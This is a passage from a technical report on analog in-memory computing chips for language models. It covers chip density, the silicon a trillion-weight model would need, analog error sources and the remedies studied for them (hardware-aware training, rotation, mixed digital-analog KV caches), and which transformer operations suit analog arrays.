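SRAM has no such limit, so EnCharge's design can reload its weights, but memory bandwidth then limits the chip's speed again. The EN100 has 32 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 68 gigabytes per second (Peddie, 2026, *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*). A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights can therefore generate at most about 10 tokens per second for one user. The H200 in the earlier measurements read its memory about 66 times as fast.

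The KV cache is a different problem because it changes with every token. Suppose a chip keeps the last 1,024 tokens in its cells and generates 65 tokens per second. It rewrites each cell about every 16 seconds, so each cell reaches 100,000 cycles in 18 days. Two recent proposals for running language models from 3D NAND avoid these rewrites by storing changing data in DRAM. *NITRO* (2026) puts intermediate results there because flash is too slow to write, and *NVLLM* (2026) keeps attention and its cache there.

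Leroux and colleagues propose gain cells for the cache instead. These cells can easily be written fast enough, but they leak so quickly that they only suit very fast models. The simulation assumes that a small model with 12 layers finishes a token in less than a microsecond, so a time constant of 5 milliseconds is plenty. At 65 tokens per second, the next token arrives after 15 milliseconds, when only about 5% of the stored signal is left. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that a complete model would be slower than their simulation, and they rely on oxide transistors, which can hold a value about a thousand times longer. Even these would need refreshing to keep 1,024 tokens at 65 tokens per second.

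### Density on real chips

If all the weights have to stay in the cells, a larger model needs more silicon. Cell size alone is a poor guide to how much. WikiChip Fuse describes Mythic's flash as almost a hundred times denser than SRAM. But in the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, which includes the supporting circuits, Mythic's 2022 chip stores about 410,000 weights per square millimetre, roughly three times the 137,000 that a digital SRAM chip from 2026 stores at 8 bits. The advantage is smaller partly because the flash chip needs converters and partly because Mythic built it on a 40-nanometre process, while the SRAM chip uses a 16-nanometre one.

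Flash inside a logic chip may not get much smaller. *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* says that manufacturers find it hard to shrink below 28 nanometres because flash needs extra heat treatment and printing steps. Microchip plans a 22-nanometre version, and WikiChip Fuse reports that many in the industry expect the technology to stop shrinking there. Phase-change and resistive cells are easier to use with newer processes because manufacturers can add them in the wiring above the transistors.

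So far this hasn't made those chips dense. Narayanan and colleagues list 66,000 and 28,000 weights per square millimetre for IBM's two phase-change chips from 2023. The lower figure is inconsistent with the number of weights and the area listed beside it, which give about 100,000 per square millimetre. Even that is below the SRAM chip's density. The second chip, HERMES, has about 16 million cells according to *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*, but stores only 4 million weights in them. Ambrogio and colleagues needed five chips of the other design for a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights.

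IBM and Micron avoided the problem by making the memory and the logic separately. Micron can build the flash on a process designed for it, and IBM's circuits can use a 14-nanometre process. Their design fits 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, according to a paper accepted for the ISSCC chip conference in February 2027. That is about 12 times the density of Mythic's 2022 chip and at least 48 times that of IBM's earlier chips.

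The density figure comes from dividing 24 million weights, spread over four arrays with 48 tiers each, by the 5 square millimetres that the supporting circuits occupy. The flash takes up far less area than the circuits, so adding tiers or shrinking the circuits would raise the density.

Stacking causes a fairly small delay, because an array can use only one tier at a time. A multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds in the chip's fast mode, so the chip could go through all 48 tiers in about 17 microseconds, compared with 9.6 microseconds for Mythic's chip to use all its weights once. Stacking looks even better for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *NASiC* (2026), a proposal for running such models on 3D NAND, argues that no other mature memory offers enough capacity.

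A finished product would probably not have a density of 4.8 million. The 5 square millimetres are an estimate, and the test chip is larger. The estimate leaves out both the network that would carry results between arrays and the digital processors that would do everything other than multiply by weights. In the test, software outside the chip did that work. The four arrays also share one set of input wires, which a product would probably have to separate. The largest network that Narayanan and colleagues ran was an image classifier with 11 million weights.

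Mythic's figure includes more of the circuitry that a working chip needs. WikiChip Fuse's *Mythic Rolls Out M1000-Series Analog AI Accelerators; Raises $70M Along The Way* lists a small processor, a digital vector engine, some SRAM and a network router in every tile, next to the flash. Mythic's cells also have 256 levels instead of 16, so the NAND chip's advantage falls from twelvefold to sixfold when counted in bits. But a product based on the NAND chip would not need its test circuits, so the product's density could be higher or lower than the NAND chip's.

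### The silicon for a trillion weights

In a funding announcement, Mythic says that its chips scale "incredibly easily" to models with a trillion weights. The area for such a model is simply the number of weights divided by the density. Narayanan and colleagues count a million as 1,024 × 1,024, so their 4.8 million is about 5 million in ordinary terms:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 200,000 mm²

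A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The model would therefore fill roughly three wafers of flash, plus three wafers of 14-nanometre logic to bond to them. The table shows the same calculation for other chips, assuming that no silicon is lost at the wafer's edge or to defects.

| Chip | Weights per mm² | Area for a trillion weights | 300 mm wafers |
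|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron, 3D NAND | 4.8 million | 0.2 million mm² | 3, plus 3 of logic |
| Mythic 2022, NOR flash | 410,000 | 2.4 million mm² | 34 |
| Digital SRAM, 2026 | 137,000 | 7.1 million mm² | 100 |
| IBM 2023, phase-change | 66,000 | 14.8 million mm² | 210 |

The trillion-weight model in the second row would need 12,500 of Mythic's M1076 chips, which hold 80 million weights each. Mythic has offered a card with 16 of these chips, which holds close to 1.3 billion weights, so the model would take about 780 cards. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, according to Nvidia's specifications, so eight of them can hold a trillion 8-bit weights.

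Mythic's proposal for data centres has 1,024 or more chiplets. To hold a trillion weights, each of 1,024 chiplets would need room for almost a billion, 12 times as many as the M1076 holds. Mythic's next chip, Vanguard, is due in 2027 and combines an analog die with a digital one. Mythic's *ANALOG ERA, sCALED UP* describes the analog die as having 30 million cells on a 28-nanometre flash process. At one cell per weight, 1,024 of these dies would hold about 31 billion weights, or 3% of a trillion, and a trillion weights would take more than 33,000 dies. If each weight took a pair of cells to allow for negative values, the 1,024 dies would hold half as many. Neither total is enough for the 70-billion-weight Llama model from the earlier examples.

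A chiplet could contain several analog dies. Mythic's *Manufacturing & Supply Chain* includes 3D bonding in the company's platform, but each chiplet would need a stack of 33 such dies to reach a billion cells. Larger dies wouldn't be enough either. WikiChip Fuse estimated that a 40-nanometre die close to the largest size manufacturers can print would hold about 300 million weights, and a perfect shrink to 28 nanometres would only double that. At the density of the IBM and Micron chip, a billion weights would fit in about 200 square millimetres, close to the 190 that Mythic's 2022 chip uses for 80 million. A thousand such chiplets could hold a trillion-weight model, but they would need memory much closer to 3D NAND than to the flash Mythic has chosen.

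## Analog errors and how models are made to tolerate them

An array that holds all of a model's weights must also compute with them accurately enough for the model to work. Errors enter at every step between the digital input and the digital output, and no single correction removes them all.

### Where the errors come from

The DAC introduces the first error by rounding each input to the nearest level it can produce and clipping any input outside its range. An 8-bit DAC has 127 positive levels, 127 negative ones and zero. A digital chip can choose a new range for every token, but Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analog Foundation Models* that analog chips usually keep one fixed range because recalculating it takes expensive hardware.

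Programming error is the difference between the conductance a cell should have and the one it ends up with after the chip has written and checked it. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, use a formula that IBM fitted to its HERMES chip:

σ = c₀ × W_max + c₁ × |W| + c₂ × |W|² / W_max + c₃ × |W|³ / W_max²

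Here σ is the typical error, |W| is the weight's size and W_max is the largest weight in the column. For weights below 29% of W_max, the constants c₀ to c₃ are 0.014, 0.224, −0.72 and 0.952. For larger weights they are 0.012, 0.245, −0.54 and 0.40. A weight one tenth the size of W_max therefore has a typical error of 3% of W_max, which is 30% of the weight itself. The error stays the same until the chip rewrites the cell, so repeating a calculation doesn't average it out.

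Read noise changes with each read because the current through a cell fluctuates. Drift is slower. In phase-change cells, the conductance falls over the hours and days after programming. Karfakis and Gupta simulated these cell errors and converted them into an equivalent number of bits. Phase-change cells had a precision of 4.6 bits one second after programming and 4.2 bits after five days, even with a correction for the average drift. Resistive cells fell from 5.2 bits to 4.0. The simulated cells could take any conductance in their range, so errors rather than a shortage of levels limited their precision to about 4 bits.

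Wire resistance mattered much less in the same simulations, where no cell's conductance exceeded 25 microsiemens. In the worst layer, it caused an error of about 4% of the typical output, while one step of a 4-bit ADC was about half the typical output. Doubling the resistance changed an image classifier's accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

Temperature can greatly affect analog errors. In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted an error model to measurements from hundreds of chips. The error model's noise setting is five times as high at 125°C as at 25°C.

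Finally, the ADC adds rounding and clipping errors, which depend on its range. Büchel and colleagues treat the range as a fixed property of the circuit that every layer of the model must share, while Karfakis and Gupta allow each array its own range.

### How one large number spoils an array

Most of these errors do more harm when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. Suppose an array's cells can reach 25 microsiemens, and programming leaves each cell wrong by about 1 microsiemens. If the largest weight is 0.5, the chip stores it as 25 microsiemens, so an error of 1 microsiemens changes a weight by 0.02. A weight of 0.1 is stored as 5 microsiemens, so it is off by about 20%.

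If a single weight of 5 is added to the array, the chip has to use 25 microsiemens for it, so 1 microsiemens represents 0.2. The weight of 0.1 then gets only half a microsiemens, and its error is twice as large as the weight.

A large input also makes the DAC less precise for small inputs. With inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 100, an 8-bit DAC needs steps of 0.79 to cover the range, so it rounds the first three to 0.79, 2.36 and 3.15. Without the 100, the steps would be 0.024.

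Language models can produce some inputs that are far larger than the rest. In one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, Karfakis and Gupta found that the largest input was 17,616 for the first token of a prompt and 9.0 for the remaining tokens. That first token belongs to a template that opens every prompt, so a digital processor can handle it once and store the result. In simulation, this cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 229 to 22.

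### Calibration and drift correction

Errors that affect a whole column in the same way are the easiest to correct. Engineers can feed known inputs into the chip, compare the outputs with the right answers, and store a scale and an offset for each column. Digital logic then applies them to every result. Engineers also calibrate the ADCs so that they all give the same reading for the same input.

The correction for drift must change over time. If the conductances in an array have fallen by 10% on average, its outputs are about 10% too small, and dividing them by 0.9 restores the average. The chip can estimate this factor by occasionally running a test input.

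A single factor can't correct cells that have drifted by different amounts, and storing a separate correction for every weight would defeat the purpose of the array. Büchel and colleagues conclude that the model must also be trained to tolerate the random errors that remain after calibration.

### Training a model to expect errors

Hardware-aware training simulates the chip's errors while the model learns. Büchel and colleagues have a finished model generate training text, so they don't need its original data, which developers often keep private. They then train a copy to match the finished model's predictions while simulating errors in the copy's calculations.

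At each step, the simulation rounds inputs and outputs to 8 bits and disturbs the weights:

W_noisy = W + γ × max|W| × τ

where max|W| is the largest weight in the column, τ is a fresh random number from a normal distribution, and γ is 0.02 to 0.03. The training method updates the clean weights, so the model can't learn to rely on one particular pattern of errors. This matters because every chip has its own pattern. After each update, the method also clips the largest weights, so that the rest can use more of the conductance range.

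The model's accuracy rose sharply as Büchel and colleagues increased the training text from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, but adding more text after that helped little. Twenty billion tokens is less than 1% of the text used to train the original models. Training on that much text is inexpensive for a company that already trains models, but a company that only runs them would have to acquire the equipment and skills, and repeat the training for each new model.

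The largest model in the study was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights. Karfakis and Gupta list its published average on four multiple-choice benchmarks as 82.1% in digital form and 79.7% with simulated analog errors after the training. Without the training, it scored 76.5% with errors in the weights alone. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 50.2% in digital form, 45.5% with the training and 38.5% without it.

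Büchel and colleagues describe the trained models as comparable to digital ones with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. An analog chip should therefore be compared with a digital chip running a 4-bit model, which moves a quarter as much weight data from memory as a 16-bit model.

Other researchers have tried to make the training less demanding or more effective. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (Li, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that leaves the weights in the array unchanged and trains small additional matrices that run on a digital processor. In a simulation of MobileBERT, a language model with 25 million weights, this worked about as well as retraining the whole model. After ten simulated years of drift, the two versions scored 85.4 and 85.1 out of 100 on a question-answering test. The owner can also change the small matrices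 for a new task without rewriting the array.

When a model is trained only to give the right output, errors in attention build up from layer to layer, and the model may learn to reach the same answer in a different way. *ABNAT* (2026) also trains the model to preserve the original attention pattern, which raised accuracy under noise by up to 11.28 percentage points.

### Rotating the numbers before they reach the array

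Changing how the numbers are spread across the array may make retraining unnecessary. A simple approach is to divide the inputs that are usually large by some factor and multiply their weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged.

*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) used this in a simulation of Llama-3-8B in which only the attention weights of the first six layers were analog. Even so, after training for a question-answering task, the model scored 24 to 32 out of 100 with 7-bit DACs and input noise, compared with 47 to 49 with perfect inputs. Rescaling, together with a protected path for the eight worst inputs, raised the score to 44. But the simulation assumed that the protected path had no input errors, which a real circuit would not achieve.

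Karfakis and Gupta object that rescaling moves the large values from the inputs into the weights, where they make cell errors worse. Their alternative, from November 2026, spreads the large values out instead. It replaces the multiplication of inputs x by weights W with

Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ)(R_in x′) + Wμ, where x′ = x − μ

The average input, μ, is measured beforehand on sample data, and subtracting it from each input is called centering. Wμ is always the same, so a digital processor can calculate it once and add it back after each multiplication. In Qwen3-1.7B, μ accounts for about a third of the inputs' total squared size, so centering removes a lot of unnecessary work from the array.

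R_in and R_out are rotations, which mix numbers without changing their overall size. For example, a 4 by 4 matrix with −½ on the diagonal and ½ everywhere else turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (−4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. Applying the same matrix again returns (8, 0, 0, 0). The matrices that Karfakis and Gupta use on the outputs mix as many as 256 numbers at a time, which reduces a single large value by a factor of up to 16.

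Before deployment, a computer rotates the weights and the chip stores the result. During inference, digital logic subtracts μ from the inputs and rotates them, the array multiplies them by the stored weights, and the ADCs read the columns. Digital logic then adds the partial sums from different arrays, undoes the output rotation, corrects for drift and adds Wμ. The extra steps add less than 1% to the number of operations in the model.

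On analog chips, the input rotation mixes only numbers that go to the same array, because otherwise one large input would spread to every array and widen the range that each ADC has to cover. The output rotation uses matrices whose rows each add up to 1, like the one in the example, because some arrays add the same error to every column and an ordinary rotation can collect all of that error in a single output. In a test with errors of this kind, an image classifier scored 82.7% with these matrices and 0.0% with ordinary ones.

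Karfakis and Gupta simulated resistive arrays with 6-bit ADCs, one day after programming. Without any changes, Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, scored 27.0% on four multiple-choice benchmarks, barely better than guessing. Rotation and centering raised this to 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the digital original. ViT-B/16, the image classifier, rose from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% for its digital original.

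With 4-bit ADCs, which save energy and area, Phi-4 still scored 70.9%. Smaller models recovered less of their digital performance. Qwen3-8B scored 63.1%, compared with 70.7% in digital form, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.0%, compared with 50.1%.

Hardware-aware training is still slightly more accurate than rotation. In the closest comparison Karfakis and Gupta could arrange, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% with rotation and 79.7% with hardware-aware training. A model trained this way could probably use rotation too, because rotation changes only how the array represents the weights, but nobody seems to have combined the two yet.

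### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token to a few of its many experts, which are separate groups of weights. Retraining such a large model is expensive, so Chowdhury and colleagues propose keeping its most sensitive parts digital, including attention and the other parts that process every token. In OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, attention has only 3.9% of the weights. But in simulation, accuracy fell more when only attention was analog than when only the less sensitive experts were, even though those experts held 81.5% of the weights.

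Chowdhury and colleagues rank the experts by the size of their largest groups of weights, since large weights have larger programming errors. At the noise level measured on HERMES, OLMoE's average score over eight benchmarks fell from 63.2% in digital form to 61.1% when fully analog. Keeping a quarter of the experts digital, along with the parts that process every token, raised it to 62.5%. With 2.5 times as much noise, doing the same raised the average from 49.7% to 59.6%. These figures leave out rounding by the DACs and ADCs, which had only a small effect on the experts in a separate test.

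Errors can also disturb the router's choices. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (*ROMER*, 2026) found that under noise, a few of OLMoE's experts received most of the tokens and many others received almost none. They overwrite the least used experts with copies of the most used ones and average the two copies' outputs, which halves the variance of the random error. They also narrow the spread of the router's scores.

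The largest model simulated was Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion weights. At 80°C its perplexity rose from 14.9 to 16.1, and the remedy brought it down to 15.3. On a set of difficult science questions, the score of DeepSeek-MoE, with 16 billion weights, fell from 47.1% to 36.8% and recovered to 43.2%. Deleting rarely used experts is risky, though, because an expert might be important for a language or subject that barely appears in these tests.

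### Accuracy on real chips

The measured results come from much smaller models. Narayanan and colleagues tested their image classifier, which has 11 million weights, on the IBM and Micron chip. The chip did the multiplications by weights, and software did everything else. On CIFAR-10, which has ten image categories, the classifier was right 95.96% of the time, compared with 96.39% when run entirely in software. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it was right 76.57% of the time, compared with 79.8% in software.

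The chip increased the number of mistakes by 12% on the first test and 16% on the second. The second loss is much larger mainly because the classifier already made many more mistakes on CIFAR-100.

Narayanan and colleagues list similar losses for earlier chips: 0.86 points on CIFAR-10 for HERMES and 1.6 points on handwritten digits for a resistive chip. Ambrogio and colleagues' five-chip speech-recognition system, the largest network in the comparison with 45 million weights, lost 0.9 points.

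*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) went much further, testing two language models with 8 billion weights each on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips. Llama-3-8B writes an answer one token at a time. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, starts with a masked answer and first fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Llama scored 74.8% in digital form and 51.2% with the analog chips. LLaDA's score fell less, from 70.2% to 62.8%. With twice as many steps, its score fell from 74.1% to 71.2%, but each answer took about twice as much time and energy.

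Feng, Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to when each model commits to a token. If an error makes Llama write a wrong number, the rest of the answer builds on it. LLaDA can leave an uncertain position blank until it has filled in more of the surrounding text. To test this explanation, they forced small diffusion models to commit to a token either immediately or eight rounds later. In a model with 45 million weights, 84% of later tokens differed from the error-free answer when the model committed immediately, compared with 27% when it waited.

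Feng, Ye and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that the whole model ran on analog chips. Digital hardware handled everything except the multiplications by weights in attention and the feed-forward layers, and the test procedure also relied on an error model fitted to the chips. Holding all of the roughly 7 billion weights in those layers at once would require room for more than 400 million on each chip, over five times as many as Mythic's M1076 can hold.

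### Larger models and longer answers

The table shows the largest model in each kind of test and how far it fell short of the digital version, with the best remedy where the study had one.

| Kind of test | Largest model | Weights | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on analog chips | Speech-recognition network | 45 million | 0.9 points |
| Partly on analog chips, token by token | Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 23.6 points |
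| Partly on analog chips, diffusion | LLaDA-8B | 8 billion | 2.9 points |
| Simulated, hardware-aware training | Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 2.4 points |
| Simulated, rotation and centering | Phi-4 | 14 billion | 2.2 points |
| Simulated, mixture of experts at 80°C | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | Perplexity 15.3 instead of 14.9 |
| Simulated, errors in the KV cache | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Perplexity 7.4 instead of 6.9 |

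A model with a trillion weights would be about 30 times as large as the largest model in these simulations and 22,000 times as large as the speech network. Some evidence suggests that larger models tolerate errors better. In the simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, larger language models generally recovered more of their accuracy. Feng, Zhou and colleagues found that errors in the KV cache raised the perplexity of Qwen3-0.6B from 12 to 81, but raised that of Qwen3-32B only from 7 to 11.

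But these models differ in more than size. Without any remedy, Phi-4 scored 58.1% on simulated phase-change arrays with 4-bit ADCs, while Qwen3-8B scored 23.9%, no better than guessing. Phi-4 is less than twice as large, so something else about its weights or inputs probably made it more robust. A frontier model could be as robust as Phi-4 or as fragile as Qwen3-8B.

Long answers are a bigger worry. Most of the good results come from multiple-choice tests, in which the model only has to rate a few given answers and never has to build on its own mistakes. Results are worse on maths problems, which do require this. Li, Ferro and colleagues wanted to train an 8-billion-weight Llama model to reason through GSM8K under 6.7% noise, their estimate for phase-change cells. The model's first attempts were so often close to random that there was little for the training to reward, so they reduced the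 noise to 3%, while acknowledging that real cells would not become any less noisy.

A rough calculation suggests that longer answers could fail much more often. Suppose each GSM8K answer takes 150 tokens, and every token has the same small chance of ruining it. Llama's fall from 74.8% to 51.2% on the flash chips then implies a chance of about 0.25% per token. At that rate, 92% of 1,000-token answers would be ruined.

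The noise in that test was high, equivalent to an error of about 15% in each weight. Feng, Ye and colleagues estimate that with a 3% error, Llama would lose only 2% of its score. Under the same assumptions, 87% of 1,000-token answers would then survive, but only 26% of 10,000-token answers.

This is probably too pessimistic, because many wrong words do no harm and reasoning models often detect their own mistakes. Sampling several answers can also help. Büchel and colleagues found that it helped their analog models at least as much as it helped models with 4-bit weights on MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems.

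Protecting the most important numbers can keep errors from growing with the length of the text. When Feng, Zhou and colleagues simulated errors in the KV cache, perplexity rose from 12 for texts of 2,000 tokens to 53 for texts of 512,000. Keeping digital copies of the cache entries for the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 held perplexity at 12. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text written by someone else, so this result doesn't show whether a model could write a long chain of reasoning without going wrong. Simulating that on a frontier model would take only GPUs and access to the weights, so the model's developer could find out before anyone builds a chip large enough to hold the model.

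## Which parts of AI work can run on analog arrays

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all language models, could not run entirely on analog arrays even if it tolerated every analog error. The arrays need fixed weights, but a transformer also multiplies together numbers that it has just calculated.

### A transformer layer, operation by operation

A transformer layer first normalises its input, rescaling the numbers to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by three grids of fixed weights, called projections, to produce queries, keys and values for the current token.

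In the attention step, the layer multiplies a query by the key of each token so far, item by item, and adds up the products to get one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer uses these shares to take a weighted average of the tokens' values, and sends the result through a fourth projection. The feed-forward part then multiplies its input by two or three larger grids of fixed weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router first chooses which experts' weights to use.

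The table shows where designers usually place each operation. The shares are for Llama 3 70B, which has no router.

| Operation | What it works on | Share of weights | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The current input | Under 0.01% | Digital |
| Four projections | Inputs and fixed weights | 17% | Array |
| Attention scores | Queries and stored keys | None | Digital |
| Softmax | All the scores together | None | Digital |
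| Averaging the values | Shares and stored values | None | Digital |
| Feed-forward layers | Inputs and fixed weights | 80% | Array |
| Expert routing | Inputs and a small fixed grid | – | Digital |
| Model's input and output layers | Mostly fixed weights | 3% | Digital |

Almost all the weights could therefore go on arrays. Karfakis and Gupta follow this division and keep the model's input and output layers digital because that is common practice. For mixture-of-experts models, Chowdhury and colleagues also keep the projections digital because these are sensitive to noise.

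Attention computed digitally doesn't need high precision. In *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (2021), Spoon, Tsai and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, with its weights stored in phase-change memory. They found a way to approach BERT's normal accuracy while computing attention digitally with numbers as short as 6 bits.

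A digital router is harder to protect because its inputs still come from analog layers. When Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 tokens through OLMoE with simulated noise, the variance of the router's scores nearly doubled on average and as much as tripled in the early layers.

The share of work that suits arrays also shrinks as the text gets longer. Llama 3 70B needs about 70 billion multiply-accumulates per token for its weights, whatever the length of the text. Attention adds

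2 × layers × query heads × numbers per head × tokens

where the 2 stands for the scores and the averaging. With 80 layers and 64 query heads of 128 numbers each, that is 5 billion multiply-accumulates at 4,000 tokens and 168 billion at 128,000. Beyond about 53,000 tokens, more than half of the multiplications involve no fixed weights at all.

### Where to put the KV cache

Non-volatile cells are unsuitable for the KV cache because they are slow to write and constant rewriting would wear many of them out. Each user also needs a separate cache, which for Llama 3 70B grows by 163,840 numbers with every token, and the chip needs enough room for the longest text it might have to handle.

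Leroux and colleagues use gain cells instead, in a circuit that also computes attention. One array holds the keys and another the values. The query enters the key array as pulses of different lengths, and the current from each token's cells adds up to that token's score. A small circuit turns the accumulated charge into a new pulse, which drives the value array. The signal stays analog between the two arrays, so the design needs no conventional ADC, only counters to measure the final pulses.

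The design changes the model in two ways. Softmax needs a sum over all tokens, which would mean wiring all the arrays together, so the circuit treats each score separately. A negative score produces no pulse, and a positive one produces a pulse whose length increases with the score up to a fixed limit. The model also keeps only the latest 1,024 tokens. Older text can still influence the answer indirectly through the layers, but the model can't access it directly.

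In simulation, attention takes 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules per head for each token, and digital control uses about two thirds of that energy. Leroux and colleagues calculate that this is 100 times faster than an H100 and uses 70,000 times less energy, though they claim only "four orders of magnitude" in their abstract.

The energy comparison probably uses a GPU that is mostly idle. The test covered one token and the 12 heads of one layer in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The analog circuit needs about 73 nanojoules for this, so the ratio implies that the H100 used about 5 millijoules. But the 16-bit keys and values take up only 3.1 megabytes, and fetching them from HBM should use about 0.17 millijoules at the 55 picojoules per byte measured on the H200. Compared with a GPU with enough work to do, the saving would still be closer to 2,400 times.

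All of this is based on simulation. Leroux and colleagues simulated the circuits for a 64 by 64 array, fitted a formula to the cells' behaviour, and used it to test two sizes of GPT-2. After retraining, the version with 124 million weights averaged 41.8% on six language tests, against 43.0% for the public model. The version with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.7%, against 55.1%. Ordinary models they trained from scratch did slightly worse than the analog versions, so they attribute the gap to the public models' longer training.

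Size is a more serious problem for current models. One GPT-2 head with 1,024 tokens takes up 0.5 square millimetres, including its control circuits. For the same number of tokens, the cache of Llama 3 70B holds 1,280 times as many numbers and would need 640 square millimetres. At 128,000 tokens, a single user's cache would take 80,000 square millimetres, more than a whole 300-millimetre wafer. Leroux and colleagues estimate that stacking oxide cells 12 high could shrink this cache's arrays to about 500 square millimetres, not counting the digital control circuits.

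An analog cache would also save little for short texts. When a GPU runs Llama 3 70B for one user with 4,000 tokens, the cache accounts for about 1% of the data the GPU reads to produce a token. For 32 users with 128,000 tokens each, the share rises to about 90%, but an analog cache would then also need far more silicon.

The mixed cache of Feng, Zhou and colleagues keeps only the first and latest tokens in digital memory. The first token matters because an error in its key affects every later token. Softmax shares must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, models tend to give most of the share to the first one. The latest tokens matter because they carry the immediate context.

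The chip keeps recent tokens in digital memory and moves them to analog memory as they get older. Writing one token at a time would use only 23% of the rows available in each write, so the chip waits to write a full batch, which uses 91%. Across nine models, combining the two memories this way cut average perplexity from 33.9 to 12.0, compared with 11.1 without noise. At 100°C, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on school-level maths problems from 42.7% to 80.2%, while using an estimated 3% more energy and 4% more time than an unprotected analog cache.

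The case for an analog cache looks weak by the same estimates. Feng, Zhou and colleagues also considered a design that reads the prompt with analog attention but generates the answer with a fully digital cache. It scored 84.8% and used only about 13% more energy in decode than the mixed cache. For very long texts, even the mixed design has to store most of the cache off the chip and load it through HBM, which is the kind of data movement that in-memory computing is meant to avoid.

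### Weights that stay and weights that stream

Flash, phase-change and resistive chips keep the fixed weights in their arrays, while EnCharge's SRAM design streams them in from outside memory. Streaming at 68 gigabytes per second limits EnCharge's EN100 to about 10 tokens per second for one user with a model of 7 billion 8-bit weights. Peddie calculates that EnCharge's four-chip card could generate about 8 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion 4-bit weights. EnCharge has not published a language-model benchmark.

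EnCharge's EN100 can compute far faster than it can read data from memory. EnCharge rates the chip at 200 TOPS, or about 2,900 operations for each byte it can read, compared with about 300 for an H100. Generating text for one user takes two operations for each 8-bit weight read, so the arrays would be busy about 1/1,500 of the time.

Prefill suits the EN100 much better than generation does, because the chip can use each weight for the whole prompt before replacing it. If the chip reached 200 TOPS at 8 bits, it could process a 1,500-token prompt in about a tenth of a second, but generating an answer of the same length would take more than two and a half minutes. A mixture-of-experts model would speed up generation. OLMoE, for example, uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights per token, so it could in principle generate nearly 70 tokens per second.

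A chip with permanent weights avoids this limit but leaves most of its arrays idle. When a model with 80 layers generates text for one user, each token passes through the layers in order, so only about one eightieth of the arrays can work at any moment. The idle arrays could process other users' tokens, but each additional user needs another KV cache.

### Idle experts and replacement models

Mixture-of-experts models leave even more arrays idle. If a layer has 16 experts and uses 4 for each token, three quarters of its expert arrays are idle for that token. Idle non-volatile cells use no energy to keep their weights, but they and their converters still take up space. On a GPU, an unused expert occupies only ordinary memory.

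In *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching*, Gao and Yang (2026) propose letting several experts share one set of converters and other supporting circuits. They simulated a 16-expert version of Llama 2 7B using figures from IBM's HERMES chip. The experts in one layer need 1,536 arrays, which would cover about 975 square millimetres without sharing.

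If the router picks two experts that share converters, one has to wait. Gao and Yang reduce these conflicts by pairing the busiest experts with the least busy ones. In a simulation that left out analog noise, the expert layers did up to 2.2 times as much work per square millimetre with this pairing and better scheduling. Sharing converters among four experts saved more space but caused more waiting.

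Sparse models do favour analog arrays in one way. A GPU saves energy by using each fetched weight for many users, but a mixture-of-experts model spreads those users over different experts. With 32 users and 4 of 16 experts active per token, each expert serves an average of only 8 users at a time. Because an array stores its weights permanently, it saves more energy relative to a GPU when the GPU's batches are this small.

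Replacing the model is another cost of permanent weights. The time depends mainly on how many cells each chip can write at once:

time = weights per chip × time per weight ÷ weights written at once

Suppose a chip has 80 million weights and setting each one takes 500 microseconds, a typical write time for NAND flash. Writing one weight at a time would take 11 hours, while writing 512 at a time would take 78 seconds. Repeatedly checking the weights would make both slower. A data centre could program all its chips in parallel, so a larger model wouldn't necessarily take longer.

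An owner who switches to a new model would have to recalibrate the columns and converters, and perhaps retrain the model to tolerate noise. A larger model would also need more chips. This is manageable for a camera that gets a new model once a year, but it is a much bigger drawback for a cloud company that switches its GPUs between models as demand changes.

### Training

Training starts with the same step as inference, a forward pass in which the model makes a prediction. A backward pass then sends the error back through the same weights to work out how much each one contributed. An array can do this if the chip drives its columns and reads its rows. The chip then has to adjust every weight slightly and repeat the whole process many thousands of times.

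Adjusting the weights is the hard part of training on analog arrays. A correction may be less than a thousandth of a weight's range, while the analog cells simulated by Karfakis and Gupta are accurate to only about 4 bits, or one part in 16. Training can still work if small pulses add up reliably, but in most cells upward and downward pulses change the weight by different amounts.

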